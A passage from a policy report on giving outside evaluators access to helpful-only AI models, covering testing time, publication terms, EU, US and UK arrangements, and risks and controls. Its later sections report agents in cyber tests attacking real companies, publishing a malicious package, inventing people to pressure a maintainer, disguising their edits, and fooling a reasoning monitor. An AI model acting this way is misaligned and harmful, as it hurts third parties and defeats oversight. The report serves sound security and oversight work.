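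Government institutes have no general right to this access. The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

### How long evaluators have

The survey's figures of two weeks or more are for the evaluators with the longest access, and some had much less. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 lasted eight days, counting the first and last. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days. UK AISI received its early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model.

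Short access limits which tests an evaluator can run. UK AISI completed four tests related to monitoring Astra's reasoning, but not the agent tests, which would have shown more directly whether the model could evade a monitor while carrying out a long task. UK AISI said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Charnock and colleagues say more generally that limited time can make an evaluation less rigorous and its conclusions less certain.

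The number of days is also an incomplete measure because developers limit how many prompts an evaluator can send. An evaluator with a low limit might need a week for agent tests that one with a higher limit could finish in a day. OpenAI, Google and Meta reported limits above those for ordinary customers, but none of them published the actual limits, so outsiders can't compare them. OpenAI and Google said the rate sometimes depended on what was technically feasible. Z.ai reported no limits in 2025.

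OpenAI said outside evaluators finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after many of its own teams had begun using the model. The evaluators' findings could still influence the public release, but they came too late to affect the decision to let staff use it. Meta said the outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use.

### Who may publish the results

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators don't need its approval to publish results from tests they run on a model after its public release. Results from before the release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators need OpenAI's permission to publish them.

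Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released suggest that this restriction can last longer for helpful-only models. The excerpts define confidential information to include non-public models and their outputs, and a version counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the planned publication date. An ordinary checkpoint may stop being confidential if OpenAI releases that same version. A developer has no reason to release a helpful-only version, so its outputs would still need approval after the ordinary model's launch. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years but makes an exception for trade secrets. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which may help explain why evaluators say so little about their access.

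OpenAI approves some independent reports, and METR, SecureBio and UK AISI have all published their own accounts of pre-release tests. METR said it did not change the conclusions or tone of its GPT-5 report in response to OpenAI's review. This is reassuring about that report, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat findings it strongly disputed. For system cards, OpenAI checks its summaries with the evaluators for accuracy and has the final say on the text.

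Some findings stay private because the evaluator wants them to. OpenAI says this applies to some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI. Giving a government body a less restricted model may therefore inform officials without telling the public much.

Google's terms allow less independent publication. The only arrangement it reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro was that Google would publish its own high-level summaries and have the final say over their content. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's experts rated how harmful the outputs were and wrote the reports. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it reviews their work and possibly redacts parts, and xAI reported the same terms in 2025. Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval after the release. Meta did not disclose its terms for Muse Spark.

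## Laws and government agreements on access

Evaluators usually get a helpful-only model because a developer chose to share one. The European Union has come closest to requiring such access. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice finished in July 2025 describes one way to comply. The United States relies on voluntary agreements between developers and federal agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, and in September 2026 it looked likely to lose early access to new American models.

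### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) mentions helpful-only models by name. The chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Under Appendix 3.4, signatories must give the teams that evaluate a model "adequate access" to it. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. Signatories must normally involve these evaluators before release, in addition to running their own tests.

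Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower a model's score. They need time to design, run and analyse their tests. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Twenty business days is four working weeks, longer than the maximum of two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google reported for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shorter periods don't by themselves show a breach, because the Code gives the figure as an example, not a minimum, and evaluators can do some of the design and analysis without the model.

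Signatories have a separate duty to support outside testing after release.

| | Before release (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent, with relevant expertise and information security | An "adequate number", chosen using published criteria |
| Versions | Those with the fewest mitigations, as appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and its counterpart with the fewest mitigations |
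| Time | Enough for the tests, for example 20 business days | Not specified |
| Exceptions | A similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator found | A similarly safe model |
| Publication | No specific rule, but evaluators must protect commercial secrets | The developer can normally delay it by at most 30 business days |

The publication rule could conflict with developers' existing contracts. Excerpts from OpenAI's agreements suggest that the outputs of a helpful-only version remain confidential even after the ordinary model launches. If an evaluator tested such a version under Measure 3.5, OpenAI could not normally block publication of the results for more than 30 business days. The Code allows a longer delay when publication would materially increase the risk, and a developer might well argue that publishing detailed biology results would do so.

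### Exceptions and disputed terms

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, although developers may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect materially different or greater risks. The exception could cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely cover a new flagship.

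Refusals could lower the new model's scores and distort this comparison. But for these benchmarks, as for other evaluations, the Code requires developers to draw out a model's abilities as fully as current methods allow.

The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator applies only if they started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. But a developer that sets very demanding security requirements might find few evaluators able to meet them.

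Most disputes are likely to be about what counts as "adequate". During drafting, an industry submission objected that the proposed terms for outside access went far beyond existing practice. The final text requires developers to consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions. A developer could argue that a helpful-only model is too dangerous to lend at all. An evaluator could reply that the Code calls for better security against such risks, not a safer version of the model. The wording slightly favours the evaluator but doesn't settle the question.

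The phrase "if it exists" is another possible loophole. A developer that never makes a helpful-only version could instead offer the released model with its filters off but its trained refusals intact. However, the Code also requires evaluations to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and it lists fine-tuning among the methods. If those people could remove the model's refusals, a test that left them in place would not meet this standard.

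Charnock and colleagues argue that the Code leaves "appropriate" access undefined in practice. The term can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, which they match to their black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access. Black-box access might suit a minor update, while white-box access might suit a model far more capable than earlier ones. Even black-box access could include a helpful-only model. Their proposal isn't binding, but it would give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary.

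Signatories must tell the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, what access outside evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to do so. They must also explain whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced the decision to release the model. The regulator should therefore be able to learn details that system cards often leave out, such as which version an evaluator tested.

### Signatories and enforcement

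Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign, while Meta said it would not.

Developers that don't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act, but can show in other ways that they comply. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later, with powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

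As of late 2026, the Commission can act against breaches of the Act, but the Code's terms on helpful-only models and testing time are not themselves law. A signatory that ignored them would lose its simplest way of showing compliance and need to persuade the Commission that its own approach was good enough. It is unclear whether the Commission could use its power over models to obtain a helpful-only version, which developers don't put on the market.

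### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI, under its earlier name, in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

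By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST also stated that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". This suggests that OpenAI was following normal practice when it lent CAISI the versions of GPT-5.5. But the phrase could describe a helpful-only model, a reduced-refusal checkpoint or a released model with its filters off. NIST doesn't name the developers that share such versions or say that the agreements require them to do so, so they may be free to stop.

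The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so an evaluator there may be unable to query a model on the developer's servers. Testing might then require a copy of the model on government-approved computers. NIST gives no details of how this would work.

The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, later removed details of the May agreements from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The removal doesn't mean the department cancelled the agreements. Several federal officials had publicly questioned whether the government should have early access to advanced models, because foreign spies might target it.

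CAISI is now called CAISSI, according to its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page still tasks the centre with making voluntary agreements with developers and describes the evaluations it leads as unclassified. A separate process covers classified tests of hacking ability.

### The unpublished testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

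The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The 30 days therefore end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Federal agencies would get access first. The order sets requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but it does not specify whether agencies should get the released version or one with fewer safeguards.

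The answer to that question might be in the framework, but the public can't read it. The White House said agencies had finished it by the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

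Press reports have revealed some of the framework's contents. Its tests measure offensive cyber abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and it exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Neither detail shows which version of a closed model developers must provide. Agencies have good reason to want one that refuses less, but it isn't publicly known whether the companies agreed to supply one.

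### Limits on CAISI's publications

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI was expected to continue its internal evaluations. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

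On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and tests.

CAISI still publishes some of its work. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But in an August letter, the congressman Ro Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and raised its lack of permanent leadership (Khanna, 2026).

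CAISI may not be able to publish its findings on closed American models, even if it publishes an assessment of a model with public weights. For closed models, readers rely heavily on developers' summaries, such as OpenAI's short account of the GPT-5.5 tests.

### State laws

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). California also requires these developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

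Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor doesn't need to test a model directly to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. None of these requirements obliges developers to give outside evaluators a helpful-only model or a reduced-refusal checkpoint.

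### The dispute over British testing

The British government had already learned in June 2026 that it could easily lose access to American models. The US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports.

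UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use it. But Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, in September without letting the institute test it first. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern within the British government and the institute, eWeek reports.

Anthropic did not publicly confirm its reasons. It again limited the model to selected American organisations, but that restriction alone can't explain the decision, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before.

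On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official explained to Politico that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

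The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request matches the sequence in the June executive order, in which federal agencies get a model before other trusted partners. But the order makes this sequence voluntary, and Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

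UK AISI continued some of its work on American models. On 28 September, it published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times. Because the reversal became public through a press report, outsiders can't tell whether it came with conditions, such as letting American agencies test first or limiting which versions Britain receives.

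Either a developer or its home government can block an evaluator's access. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic did not consent to access for Mythos 5.1. For the later models, the White House asked the companies to withhold consent. Unlike those requests, the June export order was one Anthropic was legally required to follow.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, testing by CAISI alone would not fully replace testing by UK AISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety tests mandatory. The Next Web reported both reactions in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

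Mandatory testing would give UK AISI more leverage over models sold in Britain. It would have helped less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there, and it could not override an American export ban. The EU Code would not have secured Britain's access either, because signatories choose their own outside evaluators and could comply by using American ones.

A British law would also need to specify which versions of a model developers must provide. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can test the released version as a customer, but only the developer can supply a helpful-only version. If the law guaranteed access only to models on the market, the institute would still need the developer's consent to test the helpful-only version, which is the most useful one for capability tests.

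## How a shared variant could be misused or leak, and the controls against it

A developer can cite several risks as reasons not to share a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses the model to help carry out a cyberattack. An outsider could also get hold of an evaluator's login details, dangerous answers could leak from an evaluator's files, or the model could attack real systems during a test.

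### Depth of access and missing safeguards

The most detailed public list of these risks comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all. Google, which decides what access to give evaluators, supported the project. The paper covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government testers, so its ratings do not directly apply to UK AISI or CAISI.

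The taskforce sorted the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards, for example with a jailbreak.
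- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out through an error.
- Credential compromise: someone obtains an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the authorised period.

Weaponisation, meaning real-world harm done with the model, is a possible outcome of the others.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk, and they call these ratings indicative. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, "medium" means it meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

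The paper's matrix has no row for a model without safeguards. An evaluator who sends prompts to a helpful-only model would fall under "query and inference", one of the two access types rated least risky overall. For that type, the paper rates safety bypass as high and weaponisation as medium. But a helpful-only model has no refusals to bypass, so its user already has what a successful jailbreak would provide. By the paper's own definitions, the weaponisation rating should arguably be high. The paper gives that rating to "write" access, which allows someone to alter a model's internals and remove its safety controls, and an evaluator with a helpful-only model gets much the same result without altering the internals.

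Charnock and colleagues' classification has the same gap. It puts helpful-only models at the black-box level, and most of the security risks they discuss concern what an evaluator could learn about the developer's technology, such as working out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words. The risk of misuse is separate, because it depends on which requests the model will carry out.

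| | Trained refusals in place | No trained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator can only query the model** | Misuse requires a jailbreak; the model's workings stay mostly hidden | Misuse is easy; the model's workings stay mostly hidden |
| **Evaluator can inspect and change the model's internals** | Misuse requires some extra work, such as fine-tuning; the model's workings are exposed | Misuse is easy; the model's workings are exposed |

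Keeping a model behind an API protects the developer's secrets but does much less to stop an approved user from asking for help with a crime.

### Documented cases

There is no public record of a helpful-only model leaking through an outside evaluator, or of an evaluator misusing one. The closest cases involved weights a developer had distributed, models with only their filters turned off, or a model whose safeguards nobody described.

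| Path to harm | Closest public case | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's employee misuses the model | None | – |
| Outsiders use an evaluator's credentials | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Access outlasts the contract | None | – |
| Dangerous outputs or transcripts leak | None | – |
| Someone copies or publishes the weights | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers held the weights |
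| An agent acts outside its test | Anthropic's tests in an environment built by Irregular, and UK AISI's own tests, both 2026 | Filters off |

The lack of a recorded leak is weak evidence that sharing is safe. There are only about five public cases in which outside testers clearly had a helpful-only model, all involving OpenAI. Even if every leak became public, five cases without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with leaks in as many as 45% of cases.

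Leaks may also stay hidden. Hurel and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse of AI models, and evaluators' contracts often forbid them to discuss their access. Someone who misuses a model through an API removes nothing that the developer would notice was gone. Victims may not notice either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, and that neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion.

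### Misuse by an evaluator's employee

The simplest way to misuse a shared variant is for an employee with a legitimate account to ask it for help with an attack and keep the answer. The main control is to choose carefully who gets an account. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, screening their staff and matching each person's access to their clearance or the scope of the test. Charnock and colleagues add separation of duties, which in this setting could mean that the person who designs a test doesn't also run it unsupervised.

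If a developer can weaken refusals in one field only, it can also limit the harm a dishonest employee of the evaluator could do with the model. A cybersecurity firm, for example, does not need a model that answers questions about pathogens. The drawback is that the evaluator may still meet refusals in borderline tasks, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-5.5 with its refusals intact.

Misuse is still hard to recognise, because an expert testing whether a model can improve a pathogen asks the same questions as an expert who wants to improve one. Limits on the number of prompts don't help much either, because legitimate tests use so much computing power. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its cyber ranges, so ten attempts could use a billion. A long conversation about a weapon might take 100,000 tokens, one ten-thousandth of that billion.

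Contracts and the threat of prosecution may deter an employee who expects to be caught, but they do little to deter one who is sure that nobody will read their conversations with the model. This is one reason to keep records of those conversations.

### Stolen or shared credentials

The closest case to a leak through an evaluator involved Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to an anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg, members of an online forum had gained access to the model. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to locate the model.

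The source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

The public account doesn't establish that anyone stole the credentials, since their owner belonged to the group. Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful but are less effective if the owner logs in and lets others use the session.

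It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview had its usual safeguards in that environment. But the same credentials would have given access to a helpful-only model if the contractor's account had included one. This is a good reason to put such a model behind a separate login that only the people running a particular test can use.

Attackers can sometimes get in without logging in. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that businesses connect to their customer databases, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. A token shows that a user or program has already logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or the second factor. Hurel and colleagues cite the Drift theft as an example of credential compromise, although it didn't involve an AI evaluator. Tokens that expire quickly, or work only from an approved network,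 would reduce the risk from stolen tokens.

Agents under test may also find credentials. If the test environment contains an API key, a capable agent, or anyone who breaks into the environment, could use it to run more copies of the model. Anthropic now asks evaluators to keep the keys to its API outside the agent's environment. It announced this rule and others in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after the agent incidents of the summer.

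A developer can assess an evaluator's security before granting access, then watch for logins at odd hours or from unfamiliar places. Such checks favour large evaluators with their own security teams. A small biology group may have better tests but weaker defences, so a developer that wants its expertise may have to lend it secure equipment or a secure room.

### Access that outlasts the contract

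Access that remains after an evaluation ends is probably the easiest risk to control, because the developer runs the model on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues add regular checks for dormant accounts and a checklist for ending each engagement. The developer can also take the helpful-only model offline after the last test.

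Closing access early makes results harder to check, however. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have stable access to the same version of a model, even after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. A developer could meet both needs by storing the helpful-only weights offline and reopening access for a specific repeat test.

Expiry dates on accounts also don't end exemptions that cover a whole group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The contractors were not outside evaluators, and running a model without filters doesn't make it helpful-only. Still, the case suggests that a developer should keep a list of every account and service that bypasses its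 filters, with an end date for each exemption.

### Leaked outputs and transcripts

If a model being tested for dangerous capabilities writes a working exploit or designs DNA that evades screening, the evaluator has a copy, and closing the evaluator's account does not delete it. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts could reveal information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure from evaluation data as high.

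A leaked transcript is usually less dangerous than a leaked model, because it can't answer follow-up questions or fix a plan that fails. But it may contain the best results from thousands of attempts, already checked by an expert.

The recommended controls for evaluators are rules for storing, sending and keeping the model's answers, software that detects sensitive files leaving the network, and a duty to destroy the data when the work ends. The contract can also require them to tell the developer about a dangerous discovery within a set number of hours.

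The developer can't easily verify that an evaluator has destroyed every copy, and people remember what they read. Several groups may also need access to the outputs, including the specialists who grade them. Ordinary mistakes can expose files. Hurel and colleagues cite a contractor that left a publicly accessible folder online with guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The folder contained no dangerous answers, and Business Insider found no evidence of malicious use.

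Keeping the full outputs on a secure system and letting evaluators take away only the scores can reduce the risk. This works well for multiple-choice questions and cyber tasks that software can grade. It is harder for open-ended biology tests, because specialists have to read the model's answers and would need to grade them on the secure system.

### Stolen weights

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no practical way to recall the copies. Two US senators later criticised Meta for distributing LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying model. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend to make LLaMA public, although whoever uploaded it presumably did so on purpose.

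The leak shows what can happen when a developer hands out weights, but it is weak evidence about the usual arrangement, in which the developer hosts the model and the evaluator never receives the weights.

Hosting a helpful-only model does not eliminate the risk of theft. The developer has to keep the weights on servers that outsiders can reach through an API, and an attacker might find a way from the API to the weights. The developer's own employees may also be a threat. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computing systems on which Google trains its models, though that case involved neither weights nor an evaluator.

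Some tests, such as those on classified government networks, may require copying the weights off the developer's usual servers. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments from which users cannot export files, and secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that hide data from the rest of the computer. Since they exclude government testers, they don't discuss how these controls would work inside an intelligence agency, where the developer may not be allowed to inspect anything.

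An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Distilling a helpful-only model could be particularly harmful, because the copy would learn dangerous skills along with a willingness to use them. Hurel and colleagues propose banning evaluators from collecting data for distillation. A developer can also look for suspicious patterns of queries, but a test with thousands of varied questions may look enough like distillation to cause false alarms.

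### Agents that act outside the test

The argument for the other paths rests mostly on plausible reasoning, but several agents have already attacked real systems from evaluators' test environments. In each incident, the model's cyber filters were off so that the test would measure its full ability. None of them clearly involved a helpful-only model.

Anthropic found its first three incidents in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. In the three incidents, Anthropic's models were working on capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

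In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, extracting credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it identified the target as real but continued the attack.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

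Anthropic says these versions still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. But the missing filters mattered. Anthropic later found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A properly sealed test environment would also have blocked them.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different failure, since UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. It was testing seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

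In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

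UK AISI doesn't say whether the models had their trained refusals, but it says it hadn't thought it necessary to forbid such behaviour in models with "alignment training". This suggests these models were not helpful-only.

It is unclear whether a helpful-only model would have behaved worse. A capture-the-flag exercise asks the model to attack something, so even a model with safety training may not refuse. But when Khursheed and colleagues used a system prompt to tell helpful-only models to refuse harmful requests, most of them helped anyway. An instruction to stay inside a test network differs somewhat from an instruction to refuse, but evaluators should not assume that a helpful-only model will obey it.

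By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of rules:

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A hardened test environment, by default without internet access, checked before every evaluation | Unknown flaws in the environment, and tests that need the internet |
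| Trial escape | The model tries to break out under close supervision before testing begins | Flaws that the trial doesn't find |
| Solvable tasks | Evaluators confirm that the task has a solution within its limits | Agents that go too far even when a permitted solution exists |
| Explicit limits | The prompt names the permitted targets and actions, and says "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access" | Models that ignore the instruction |
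| Live monitoring | Software watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person and ends the run | Monitors that the model's reasoning misleads |

The last gap has occurred in practice. When Anthropic ran a newer type of monitor on the records of its incidents, the monitor missed Mythos 5's attack. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A separate set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor that checks network traffic is harder to mislead, because a connection to an outside address looks the same whatever the model writes about it.

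UK AISI's experience also shows the value of detecting unauthorised activity quickly. The agents' activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. It then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation might have ended the activity three days earlier. The institute now plans to require a justification for internet access in each test.

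Anthropic has resumed outside cyber tests under its new rules. The rules apply only to cyber evaluations, so they don't cover, for example, a biologist questioning a helpful-only model. They are also meant to contain the model, not a dishonest user.

Better-behaved models might make such incidents rarer, but evaluators can't count on it. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But UK AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

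### The conflict over records

Most of these controls work better if someone records what the evaluator asked and what the model did. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching stored transcripts. The earliest of the first three happened in April, about three months before the search. A fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. If Anthropic had deleted its records after 30 days, it would probably have missed the April and January incidents.

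Evaluators have good reasons to want the opposite, zero data retention, in which the developer stores nothing. A test is useful only while its questions are secret. If a developer keeps the questions, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which would then score well without being more capable. A government's questions could also reveal what its scientists know about a weapon, or which threats worry them. The EU Code of Practice gives evaluators some of this protection by limiting how developers may store and analyse data from outside tests.

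Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns of queries and that everyone involved keep data to a minimum. They don't say how to reconcile the two, though several arrangements might do so.

| Arrangement | Who can read the test questions | How misuse comes to light | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the records | Developer and evaluator | Developer searches them | Exposes the test |
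| Evaluator keeps the records | Evaluator | Evaluator's security team searches them | The evaluator investigates itself |
| Third party keeps the records | Evaluator and third party | Third party searches them after a complaint or an alert | Another organisation to trust and protect |
| Automated alerts, with no stored text | Evaluator, and briefly the developer's software | Software alerts the developer | Many false alarms |
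| On-site or classified room | Evaluator and whoever controls the room's computers | Supervisors and local records | Slow, and one side has to trust the other's equipment |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Only through a monitor inside the enclave | Also hides misuse |

Evaluators can keep useful records themselves. UK AISI used its own transcripts and network data to reconstruct what the agents had done. That worked because the institute wanted to find out. Someone misusing the model could delete any records they control, so the evaluator would need to store records where the testing staff can't alter them.

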